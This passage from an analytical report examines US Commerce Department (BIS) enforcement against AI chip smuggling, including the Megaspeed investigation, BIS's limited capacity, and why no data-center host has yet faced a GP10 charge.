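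That decision concerned one person and was made before the December indictment, so it does not clear the company. But it shows how much US officials depend on other governments. The June 2025 site inspection was possible because Singapore law enforcement took part. If Singapore had refused, BIS could have listed Megaspeed sooner for not cooperating, but it would have had no power to enter the building.

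### BIS's enforcement capacity

BIS has few staff for the number of chips it has to track, especially abroad. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, reported in 2023 that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress has increased BIS's funding since then, but the region's data centers have also grown quickly.

The two departments defended their record in their November statement, saying that six investigations under the Trump administration had led to charges against 17 defendants for smuggling billions of dollars of semiconductors (黃, 2026, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, on the Taiwanese news site Yam). They also said that the Commerce Department's export control fines had reached a record high, 18 times the level under the Biden administration.

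Total fines are a poor guide to a host's risk because a few large settlements with manufacturers can account for most of the total, even if BIS opens no cases against data centers. In February 2026, for example, Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over chipmaking equipment that reached the Chinese company SMIC.

The Megaspeed investigation has also raised doubts about whether BIS used the capacity it had. The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department halted its investigation in 2025 and passed it to the Justice Department after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators and cited a senior Commerce official's approval. Commerce officials said the senior official had not told investigators to share information with Nvidia and had not intervened. The departments' joint statement presented the transfer as a normal step after the June 2025 inspection (吳, 2026, *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度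 駁不準確報導*). This account is plausible, since the Justice Department prosecutes all federal export crimes. But it does not explain why BIS waited 17 months after the inspection to list Megaspeed, when it can list a company on the basis of risk alone.

### Why no host has faced a GP10 case

Part of the explanation is that knowledge is hard to prove. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say they have messages in which the defendants discuss the real buyer. A host's records are more likely to show an unusual login, an unfamiliar company on an invoice and that an employee thought both were odd. BIS might struggle to prove from this evidence that the host was aware of a high probability of diversion. However, it charged Unisol on the strength of one outside warning, so it should be able to charge at least a few hosts that received clear warnings.

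Officials also have easier charges available, because most civil cases do not require proof of knowledge. An earlier version of BIS's penalty guidance, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), cites section 764.2(e) as a violation that requires knowledge, but adds that BIS may treat a violation of any provision as knowing. An official with good evidence of knowledge could therefore charge an unlicensed export and use that evidence to argue for a larger fine. This explains why exporters and brokers rarely face section 764.2(e) charges alone. It is a weaker explanation for hosts, because a host that only ran the servers has not exported anything.

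The location of the chips probably matters more. In the main US cases, prosecutors allege that the chips went to China or were on their way there. The companies running them are therefore likely to be Chinese, with staff and property beyond the reach of US courts. BIS can charge them but would probably not collect a fine. Adding them to the Entity List is quicker and cuts off more of their supplies.

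Data centers in Malaysia and Singapore used to be free to rent computing power to Chinese customers, so they had much less reason to use smuggled chips. Now that large rentals need a license, there will be more violations involving chips in countries whose governments cooperate with BIS. The first GP10 case against a host could well come from an unlicensed rental, since the host's own contracts would show who the customer was and how many chips it had.

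There has also been little time to bring cases since BIS published its guidance on Chinese-designed chips in May 2025, and investigations often take years. BIS's 2020 decision on Nordic Maritime came nearly three years after the charges and still left the penalty open. The Justice Department had been working on the December 2026 indictment for more than a year. Under the usual five-year statute of limitations, a host that knowingly serviced diverted chips in mid-2025 could still face charges in 2030.

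Deterrence is the hardest explanation to test, because a host that obeys the rule leaves the same public record as one that BIS never notices. Nvidia's refusal to support diverted products is consistent with deterrence, and some hosts may have turned customers away after reading the 2025 guidance. The scale of the alleged smuggling suggests that many people were not deterred, but they were mostly traders who expected to sell the servers quickly. A company with a permanent building and a bank loan may be more cautious.
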